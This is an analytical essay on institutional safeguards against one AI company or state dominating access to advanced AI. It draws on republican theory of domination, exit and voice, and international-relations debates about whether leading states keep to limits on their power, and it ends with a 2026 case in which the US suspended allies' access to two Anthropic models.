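# Institutional safeguards against domination of advanced AI by a single lab or state

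## What domination means, and what voice and exit can do about it

Institutional safeguards against the domination of advanced AI are rules, treaties and shared organisations that would stop one company or government from deciding alone who may use the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. They matter because so few developers can build such systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are nearly all American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, Poleg added up the estimated computation behind notable AI models for each year and found that the two countries now account for nearly all of it. His data come from Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, and cover only a selection of models, so they don't measure all of a country's AI activity.

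That makes the United States, and behind it China, the leading states. A secondary state has no developer at the frontier and depends on others for the most capable systems. Many writers call the larger secondary states middle powers. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, is about countries like the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. Companies divide in a similar way. Smaller developers build AI models or products but lack the computing power to train at the frontier, and many build on a frontier developer's model.

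### Who holds the compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a count of large AI clusters by location.

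Using customs records, Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An October 2026 explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live, which draws on Epoch's figures, puts the American share of new capacity at about 78% for the first half of 2026 and India's share of the world total at 1.6%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, projects a European share of around 5% in 2031, which would be no gain on the Oxford figure.

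National shares are a rough guide to control, however, because users can rent a distant cluster through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so some of the companies on which other countries depend themselves rent compute.

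Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) also distinguishes between where a firm is based and where it operates. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Neither link by itself gives a government control. A secondary state that hosts an American data centre therefore has more compute on its territory but does not necessarily gain any say over it.

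The United States also relies on a foreign supplier, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

### What a user loses when access ends

A frontier developer usually keeps its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on servers that it owns or rents. A hospital in another country uses the model by sending requests to those servers. The developer can cut off the hospital by closing its account, and the developer's government may be able to order it to do so. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough compute can run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, but the developer doesn't have to publish the next version.

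Abecassis and colleagues see a choice between "dependency" and "weakness" for states without a frontier developer. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, restricted service, being denied the best capabilities, foreign values built into the models, and poor terms of trade. A state that limits its use of these systems avoids some of those risks, but may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

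The Astralis Foundation expects that once AI does most mental work, countries will need reliable access to it to have a relevant economy, a working security apparatus and sovereignty. AI that capable is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all economically useful mental work. This forecast is disputable, but the case for safeguards doesn't depend on it, because losing access can already do harm. A tax office that runs on a foreign model is exposed to that risk now, as allies of the United States had reason to notice when it restricted their access in 2026. A smaller developer may lose its only product in a day if a supplier that sells a competing one cuts off its access.

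### Why a kind supplier still dominates

Tolvia is an imaginary secondary state whose hospitals, tax office and power grid all run on one American company's model. The company charges little, delivers each new version on the day of release and has never turned down a request.

On Philip Pettit's account, the company still dominates Tolvia. Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to modern parties of that name. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) holds that one agent dominates another in a choice when it can interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. Interference here means removing an option, replacing it with a different one, for example by attaching a penalty, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An AI supplier could do all four: cut Tolvia off, triple the price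 if Tolvia passes a law the supplier dislikes, secretly serve a weaker model under the same name, or threaten to do so.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker can speak freely only because the employer permits it, and the employer can withdraw that permission.

The argument carries over to states fairly easily. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit recalled that in the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they were still under Parliament's power. A supplier that gives generous access at its own discretion is in roughly the same position as Parliament. Generous terms may even make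 things worse, because the better they are, the more of its public services Tolvia will build on them and the more it will lose if they change.

"Domination" here means holding power over others that they cannot check, whether or not the holder uses it against them. The term doesn't imply bad motives, and it doesn't mean the same as inequality. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a rich country and a poor one might pass it. Tolvia fails the test if its finance minister has to consider the risk to the hospitals before taxing the company.

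One old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. On this view, if the company has every commercial reason to keep Tolvia happy, the risk of interference is small, and that risk is what counts. Pettit answers that a person with a reliably benevolent master is fairly safe but still has a master. Governments also have a practical answer, which is that chief executives and administrations change during the life of a power grid. The objection still has some force where money is short, because a state that thinks the danger is tiny may prefer to spend on hospitals rather than safeguards.

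A harder objection concerns what Tolvia had a right to. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks that interference means invading someone's body or property or leaving them worse off than they are entitled to be. An American official could say that Tolvia was never entitled to American models, so declining to sell one takes nothing away. This seems a good reply for a new model that Tolvia has never used. It is much weaker once patients depend on the service, and weaker still when the supplier threatens to withdraw it to influence Tolvia's tax law, which Tolvia already had the right to decide.

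Pettit is happy to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. So Tolvia's dependence matters because of its effect on patients and taxpayers there. It also follows that guaranteeing powerful AI to a government that oppresses its own people could reduce domination between states but increase it within that state.

The republican advice is to make the master "less of a master," in the encyclopedia's phrase, rather than a nicer one, either by curbing the master's power or by reducing people's dependency on the master. Theorists disagree about what curb is sufficient. Some say that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it, so a binding contract could be enough. Others want the people subject to the power to control it themselves, directly or indirectly, and would insist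 on a vote.

### Companies, states, and the two together

The holder of unchecked power over AI may be a company, a state, or a state and its companies acting together, and the remedies differ.

A company can dominate its customers and rivals by changing prices, retiring a model or favouring its own products. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) call this structural power, because the company's position gives it influence even before it lobbies or threatens anyone. They identify concentrated computing resources as one source of this power. Contracts, competition law and other suppliers can help constrain the company, and a customer can usually take it to court.

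A state can dominate other states through export controls. Srivastava and Bullock give the example of American semiconductor controls aimed at China. Courts are much less useful against this kind of domination, because the state that imposes the controls also makes the law under which the company operates. Other states must rely on treaties, retaliation, or the leading state's wish to keep its allies.

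Srivastava and Bullock expect public and private power to be entangled, with both cooperation and conflict, rather than technology companies replacing states. This combination is the most difficult for Tolvia. A ten-year contract with the company doesn't bind Washington, and even if Washington signs a treaty, the company doesn't have to keep selling at a price Tolvia can pay. Each can also blame the other for a refusal. A safeguard therefore has to cover both. The conflict between them also gives Tolvia an opening, because a company that wants foreign revenue has reason to argue against a ban.

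### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) sets out the standard theory of how people can respond, through exit or voice, when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change things from within, by anything from grumbling to protest. For institutions concerned with AI, voice is a recognised way to influence a decision before it is made, and exit is the ability to leave an arrangement or supplier without intolerable losses.

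A believable threat to leave makes voice stronger. Suppose the company announces worse terms. Let *S* be the value to Tolvia of staying on those terms, *O* the value of its outside option (what it would have if it left), and *C* the cost of moving. Tolvia will leave only if *O* − *C* > *S*. If *S* is 6, *O* is 8 and *C* is 3, leaving yields 5, so Tolvia stays, and the company knows it will. If Tolvia has kept its data and software portable and *C* falls to 1, leaving yields 7. The company then has a reason to listen, and Tolvia may get better terms without leaving. The threat also works only if the company would mind losing Tolvia, and it may not mind losing a small country, however good that country's alternatives are.

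Easy exit can also weaken voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argues that the more easily people can leave, the less likely they are to speak up. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the most effective critics. Rulers can exploit this, as Latin American governments did by encouraging their opponents to go into exile. Hirschman wrote that the right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A leading state could similarly offer a private deal to the most troublesome member of a joint body, leaving the smaller members without their best advocate.

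Exit tends to undermine voice, but Hirschman accepted in 1993 that it does not always do so; in East Germany in 1989, mass departures and mass protests had reinforced each other. He also came to think that he had underrated voice, explaining in his later reflections on *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that he had treated exit as generally effortless, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as typically demanding. That describes a shopper choosing between brands. A government that has rebuilt its services around one model faces nearly the reverse, since a diplomatic note is easy to send and leaving may take years. But a supplier can ignore such a complaint from a customer who cannot leave. Similarly, loyalty among allies gives voice time to work, but it also lets the leading state assume that they will stay.

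### The ladder of safeguards

Voice and exit both come in degrees. The six safeguards below range from the weakest check on a supplier to the ability to do without that supplier. In each case, the company and the American government are considering whether to withdraw the model that Tolvia's hospitals depend on.

| Safeguard | What the dependent party holds | Tolvia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice of a decision and the reasons for it | Tolvia learns in March that the model will go in June. |
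| Consultation | Notice, information and a hearing before the decision, without power to block it | Tolvia's health minister tells the Americans, while they are still deciding, which wards would close. |
| Vote | A counted share in the decision | Tolvia casts 2 votes out of 100 against withdrawal and needs others to join it. |
| Veto | Power to block the decision alone | Tolvia refuses its consent, and the model stays in service. |
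| Guaranteed access | A binding promise of continued use, with stated conditions for suspension | Tolvia's hospitals keep the model for three years unless an arbitrator finds that Tolvia broke the agreed security rules. |
| Departure | The ability to leave at a bearable cost | Tolvia moves its hospitals to a second supplier over six months and treats patients throughout. |

Rights to information and consultation don't change who makes the decision. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without law, so a consultation right might be a check in an alliance where overriding a member in public is embarrassing. Where it isn't embarrassing, consultation gives Tolvia a hearing but no check on the decision.

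Votes and vetoes are mainly available in a joint project, an organisation through which several governments own and oversee the development of advanced AI. Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually according to investment or use, so a state with 2% of the votes can lose every time. A veto lets even a small state block a decision, but it can't force others to act. Tolvia could use one to block a withdrawal, for example, but not to make anyone train the next model. If every member holds a veto, the project may decide very little.

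An access guarantee replaces the supplier's discretion with a rule, while exit reduces the dependency itself. The order is not strict, and a small state may well do better with a sound guarantee than with a vote it will usually lose. But if the leading state can break the guarantee without consequence, it still has its discretion. The guarantee's value depends on who enforces it and on what Tolvia could do if enforcement failed.

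## Why a leading state would accept limits on its own power

A veto or an access guarantee takes a decision away from a state that could otherwise make it alone. The United States doesn't need Tolvia's permission to block the export of a model, and no foreign court can make it seek that permission. So the United States has to agree to any limit on itself, and then keep to it when breaking it looks attractive. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether powerful states ever keep to limits in that situation.

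### Ikenberry's bargain

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks leading states sometimes accept limits on their own power because it benefits them. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) starts with a war that leaves one state far stronger than the rest. The winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to use its lead to build an order they will accept. The other states fear both domination and abandonment, so a winner that wants their cooperation has to convince them that it will do neither.

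A leading state binds itself by setting up institutions with rules about how states, itself included, may use their power. In exchange, other states commit themselves to arrangements that suit it. The leading state gives up some of what it could take now for benefits that last longer, which makes sense if its lead won't last. In Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book, Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry's premise that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base".

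Other states stop resisting because the rules limit what anyone can do with a temporary advantage. Ikenberry compares this arrangement to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result if it knows that the winners can't use their term to exclude it permanently. Similarly, a state that loses a dispute under shared rules has less reason to arm or to organise a rival bloc. Over time, governments and firms build their plans around the institutions, which become harder to replace, so the order can last after the leading state has lost its advantage.

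In Ikenberry's account, a wide gap in power makes the bargain more likely because the leader has more to offer and the other states have more to fear. Democracy also makes it more likely, because outsiders can observe and lobby a democratic government as it makes decisions, which makes its promises easier to believe.

Ikenberry's three main cases had different outcomes. In 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was the leading state, and the powers considered a general security guarantee. The plan failed mainly because the governments couldn't make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, followed the personal and rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans for institutions, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach, and blames its collapse on Wilson's stubbornness, America's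 poor use of its power, and conflicts among the allies. The bargain worked after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, a security treaty with Japan, and the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending.

That is one clear success in three attempts, and even the success is hard to interpret. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to lock the other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". The Cold War also gave the allies a reason to cooperate regardless of the institutions. He therefore relies heavily on the fact that the alliances continued after 1991, when the Soviet threat had gone. The failure of 1919 is also a problem for his theory, because there was a gap in power then, though a smaller one than in 1945, and the main Western powers were democracies. His conditions therefore seem to make the bargain possible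 without making it likely.

Whether the argument applies to AI depends largely on what the United States expects to happen to its lead. If it expects Chinese or other developers to catch up within a few years, it has a reason to write favourable rules while it can. But if it expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so that its lead widens, the argument's premise that the leader's power will decline no longer holds, and the United States would do better to wait and concede less.

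### Why weaker states sign up

Joining is also risky for a weaker state, because it ties itself to a partner that could dominate it. Ikenberry adds that a state that expects the leader to decline might prefer to stay out and wait for better terms.

Grieco (1995), in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*, argues that weaker states join institutions with a stronger partner to get "voice opportunities", or regular chances to influence what that partner does. His example is Europe's single currency. Under the earlier European Monetary System, Germany's central bank in effect set monetary policy for its neighbours. A common central bank would give France and the others a say in those decisions. Grieco notes that the idea has a long history among realists, citing Hans Morgenthau's argument in the 1950s that France was using the European Coal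 and Steel Community to contain German power.

This explains why France wanted the deal better than it explains why Germany agreed to it. *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2007) examines two reasons Grieco suggests for Germany's agreement. German officials may have believed they could still protect price stability inside the union, but in that case the union didn't constrain them much. Or they may have accepted limits in exchange for a stronger European front against Japan, but in that case their agreement is explained by competition from outside Europe. The explanation has the same gap when applied to AI. It is much easier to see why Tolvia would want a seat on a board that makes decisions about the model its hospitals use than why a leading state would agree to one.

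### What the realists reply

Realists explain world politics mainly by how power is distributed among states, and many think Ikenberry overstates how much institutions matter. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. On this view, a rule that limits the United States will last only as long as it serves American interests.

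Ten years after the Soviet collapse, NATO had not weakened and the Western states had not drifted back into rivalry, although realists had expected both. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry reasonably attributes this to the binding effect of institutions, which realists had left out.

Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubts that institutions can restrain a state as strong as the United States. He argues, in a passage Nau quotes in the letters, that an institution that is the strong state's instrument can bind weak states but not its owner, while an independent institution lacks the power to bind the strong state. Schweller instead thinks the allies stayed after 1991 because they believed American intentions were benign.

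Nau finds this odd coming from a realist, since realists usually claim that great powers expand when they can. Schweller answers that the United States did expand. It hurried to enlarge NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan, which he doesn't see as the record of a bound hegemon. The Iraq War began within a year after these letters, despite objections from France and Germany in NATO and the United Nations. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, counts the war among the later developments his argument has to face.

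Robert Jervis accepts Schweller's main point, that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thinks institutions have their effect earlier, by shaping what leaders want and are able to do. Officials get into the habit of working with allies, and groups at home come to depend on an institution and defend it. Institutions can also affect which tools a government has in a crisis. Germany has no nuclear weapons today, for instance, partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status during the Cold War. But Jervis thinks power and distance let the United States resist much of this influence, which is partly why he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

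Ikenberry's theory seems best at explaining why a leading state would set up institutions that limit its own power, and why those institutions are hard to replace. The realists better explain what happens when a rule blocks something the leader badly wants. Tolvia needs protection in that situation, because its hospitals lose their model as soon as the leader decides to cut off access. Jervis's slower influences might help, but they took decades to develop in NATO, and AI may advance too quickly for that.

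### When a promise stops paying

This dispute arises from what political scientists call the commitment problem. A state may sincerely promise not to use power it will gain later, yet everyone may know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it has that power. James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used the problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

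Eilstrup-Sangiovanni models the problem as a two-period game between a rising state and a declining one. Suppose they are evenly matched today and a war would inflict losses on each equal to a tenth of the disputed territory's value. The declining state can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.4. Later, its chance of winning falls to 0.2. Fighting is then worth only 0.1 to it, and the rising state can demand nearly everything else. Because the declining state expects this, it may attack now, although both states would have preferred a lasting settlement at 0.4.

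A single inequality captures the problem for promises in general. Let *G* be what a state gains by breaking its promise, *V* the value to it of continued cooperation, and *P* the penalty it expects for breaking the promise. The promise holds while

*G* < *V* + *P*

Suppose the leading state has promised Tolvia and several other partners continued access to its best models and a vote on withdrawing them. With today's models, breaking the promise would be worth 20 to the state, for example through better trade terms. But it would lose cooperation worth 30 in revenue, skilled researchers and reliable chip supplies, and the partners could impose a penalty of 5. Since 20 is less than 35, the state keeps its promise, and it would do so even without the penalty.

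A jump in capability then makes sole control of the new system worth far more, in military strength as well as money, so *G* rises to 90. Cooperation may also become more valuable, because there is more to sell, so let *V* rise to 40. The promise no longer holds, since 90 is more than 45, and it would hold only with a penalty above 50. If the new system can also do the work of the partners' researchers, cooperation might be worth only 15, and the penalty would have to exceed 75.

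Deterrence depends on the expected penalty. If the leading state thinks there is only an even chance that its partners will impose the penalty, they need one above 100 to match the effect of a certain penalty above 50. A promise that looked safe for years can therefore fail without anyone having lied. A state's conduct while the deal is easy to keep is also little evidence of what it will do when keeping it is hard, because it would have behaved the same way whether or not it meant to honour the deal later.

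History gives some support to the worry that a leading state would not keep to limits on its power. Choi, in a doctoral thesis on power shifts and international institutions, argues that great powers which have grown stronger tend to challenge older rules that apply to all states. No world police force exists to enforce penalties, so a sovereign state that loses a vote can ignore it. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, base their model of voting on this lack of enforcement and suggest that it helps explain why so many organisations require unanimity.

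Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks reputation is often enough to keep states honest on small economic matters, but not where they believe their survival is at stake. She suggests three stronger devices, which could create a penalty of 50 or 75.

- States can stop the gap from opening, by moving resources between members or pooling their armed forces. The nearest equivalent in AI would be joint control of a large part of the compute.
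- They can make leaving expensive. Members might exchange "hostages", assets that would be stranded on the other side if the arrangement broke down, or make investments that are worth little outside it. Data centres on partners' territory could do this job.
- They can create gains that exist only while the institution does. She treats this as a supplement, since such gains tend to appear only once the other devices have made cooperation safe.

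If the leading state in the example had put data centres worth 60 on its partners' soil, and the partners could really shut them down, the total penalty for breaking its promise would be 65. That would be enough to make the state keep its promise in the milder case, which requires a penalty above 50, but not in the other case, which requires one above 75.

While the leading state means to keep its promise, it gives up almost nothing by accepting a large penalty for breaking it. Its partners should therefore ask for the penalty before the jump, when they have more to offer and it has less to lose. A leading state that foresees the jump may refuse for the same reason, and its refusal would be useful evidence of what it expects.

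Strong states have accepted limits on their power before. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites the German Zollverein, a nineteenth-century customs union in which Prussia had half the population and most of the wealth but only a quarter of the votes in the legislature. Similarly, Holland had more than half the population of the United Dutch Provinces but only one vote. In her theory, however, a rising state accepts such terms largely because its neighbours could otherwise attack before it gets too strong. The United States' partners will not invade it over access to an AI model used in hospitals, so they need another way to penalize it for refusing limits, or an offer good enough to make penalties less important.

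### What a joint project would offer Washington

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he describes as work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and eight allies build AGI jointly. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and need allied support only for major decisions. Members would ban frontier training for AI research outside the project. The main reasons he gives for the United States to join are shared costs, talent and chips.

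He projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Members would invest in proportion to their shares, so the other eight founders, with 15% between them, would pay $150 billion. But American companies and their investors, rather than the government, now pay for training, so joining would save Washington money only if it had already decided to pay for AGI itself.

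Accepting limits could help the United States recruit talent, because foreign researchers may hesitate to help build AGI if it would leave the country wholly dominant. MacAskill also expects a joint project to recruit Americans who wouldn't want to work on a purely national one, and to make them more willing to accept strict security. This is plausible, though many foreign researchers already work for American companies without any assurance of such limits. In the inequality, talent adds to *V* now but may add very little once AI systems do much of the research.

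Chip supply is probably a better reason. The project could secure priority access to advanced chips and persuade TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, to expand production. But most AI compute already ends up in the United States, so a joint project would mainly protect it from losing an advantage it already has. The value of that protection to Washington depends on how likely it thinks a cut-off in chip supply is.

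Another reason, according to MacAskill, is that outside checks would make it harder for anyone in the United States to seize control through AI. American citizens should value this highly, but the officials who would have to sign the treaty may value it less because it limits them.

One precedent is Intelsat, a jointly owned satellite network that the United States set up in the 1960s even though it had the technology and money to go ahead alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that other countries did not put substantial pressure on it to share. The United States wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a private monopoly run by AT&T. Imposing a system on other countries would have undermined its propaganda value, and the United States needed their agreement to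 put ground stations on their territory anyway.

This supports Ikenberry's claim that restraint can serve the leader's interests, but it also shows that restraint depends heavily on those interests lasting. After the Cold War ended, Washington cared much less about winning over developing countries through satellites. Intelsat was also facing heavy competition by then, and its members privatised it in 2001. Rivalry with China could give Washington a similar reason for restraint, but only if it thinks foreign goodwill helps it win. A frontier model also needs less foreign cooperation than a 1960s satellite system did, because it can run from data centres in Virginia without stations all over the world.

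### What others could threaten

MacAskill also lists threats that could push the United States towards a joint project. These threats differ greatly in how much the states making them would have to sacrifice.

| Threat | Cost to the states making it | How believable |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips or chipmaking machines | A major export industry, and perhaps American military protection | Fairly, if suppliers act together and early |
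| Supply China instead | All of the above, plus a stronger China | Barely, for an American ally |
| Ban citizens from working on American AI | Little money, but a harsh restriction on their own people | Weakly, because researchers can emigrate |
| Close markets to American AI | Loss of the best systems for their own firms and hospitals | Somewhat for a large market, hardly at all for Tolvia |
| Build a rival programme | Huge sums over many years | Weakly at present |
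| Cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war | Possibly national survival | Not from allies, conceivably from a nuclear-armed rival |

Withholding chips and machines would put the most pressure on the United States, because it could not quickly replace the suppliers, however much it spent. But the effect would be slow, since existing data centres would keep running and a cut-off would reduce next year's compute more than this year's. The United States could retaliate in the meantime, and the suppliers would have to keep cooperating despite that.

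According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, European governments in the 1960s considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough and negotiated for the best deal they could get. The European Union is in a similar position in AI because it has so little of the world's compute. MacAskill's variant, in which allies buy up chips and offer to use them only in a joint project, would be cheaper than a rival programme, but American companies would have to sell them the chips and the US government would have to allow it.

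MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look very unlikely today. He thinks this could change if governments came to believe that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it. He considers a joint project more likely in that world, but he thinks that world is less likely than one in which American leaders see AI as a very big deal on the scale of electricity. However, the fears that would make allies bolder would also raise *G* for Washington, since controlling AGI alone would look more valuable. It isn't obvious which effect would grow faster.

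His other answer is that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. He's probably right that modest demands need less pressure. But limits that barely constrain Washington may give Tolvia almost no protection. The parts of his plan that matter most to other states let them block major decisions, and Washington has the most reason to resist those parts.

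### What Washington has said

In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI during a visit to the United Nations. President Trump dismissed any suggestion of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. His administration had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers, until American authorities had reviewed them.

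This doesn't strictly rule out a joint project. A body in which Washington holds most of the votes is far from worldwide regulation, and a president who dislikes the United Nations might still like a club that he controls. MacAskill designed his proposal with that sort of preference in mind. But the request about Britain suggests that the administration wants to keep its discretion. Britain is one of the closest American allies and has expertise to offer, yet Washington still wanted to decide first. So the administration seems either to see little value in binding itself or to expect allies to keep cooperating without any promise.

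The second explanation would be a reasonable bet on the evidence so far. If allies will keep buying American models and supplying chips whatever Washington does, Washington gets *V* without a treaty, and signing one would only leave it worse off. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state binds itself because others would otherwise resist. If they don't resist, it has little reason to accept limits in exchange for their consent.

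A later administration might think differently, which could help or hurt Tolvia. One election could bring in a president who wants a treaty, and the next could bring in one who wants to leave it.

### What Beijing has reason to want

Most of this theory concerns relations among allies. Glaser (2019) criticizes the concept of a liberal international order on similar grounds, arguing that it deals with how members treat each other and explains little about relations with states outside. Ikenberry does claim one effect on outsiders, arguing that Soviet leaders tolerated a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If so, a binding agreement between Washington and its allies might reassure Beijing a little. But the Soviet Union was in steep decline and had few alternatives, whereas China has its own frontier AI developers.

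In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed and care mainly about survival. A decisive advantage over China would have to include the power to defeat its nuclear deterrent. On these assumptions, an American project would threaten China's existence, and Beijing might rationally respond with espionage, sabotage or even a limited attack before the project was finished.

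Some analysts conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that both held back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose Beijing values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while Washington races at 0. If *p* is the chance that Washington holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* to Beijing and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, Beijing would do better by racing however much it trusted Washington, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

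The argument therefore depends largely on whether winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman say it is, because a race risks war, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power inside the winning country. A government that feared losing control of AI less, or welcomed concentrated power at home, might disagree. They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary civilian AI, which would help raise *p*. This is doubtful if companies train the most powerful systems in the same data centres that serve their customers. Katzke and Futerman also deduce what a rational state would want from assumptions they don't defend, so their argument isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

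MacAskill's plan leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a small share of the equity, and a commitment that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. China would have to give up its own frontier development first, then rely on that commitment when members had the most to gain from breaking it.

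## What happened in 2026 when allies had no guarantee of access

In June 2026 the American government cut off its allies, without warning, from the two most capable models Anthropic had released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban 18 days later. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is a version of the same model with extra safeguards, meant for general use. No treaty guaranteed the allies access to either model, so the episode fairly indicates what a secondary state can count on without a guarantee.

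In early June, allies had reason to expect a steady supply of American AI. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The US government also had a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, tools and models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show new models to the government before release and explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

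### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

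The letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company separately that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic knew that the government was worried. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had already asked the company to pause the release, without success. Users abroad learned of the suspension when the models stopped working.

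Lutnick's department made the decision without a formal review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that none was needed, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but a letter that imposes a licence requirement doesn't need their approval. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in cutting off allies' access.

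### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will get the product. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to cover every foreigner in every country.

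It is also doubtful that a foreign user of Fable receives an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

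Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. It finds the objection weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can slowly work backwards from it to the source code.

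The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and calls the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers might qualify if they help someone mount a cyberattack. That would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign use, unless the company's filters can't be trusted to catch them.

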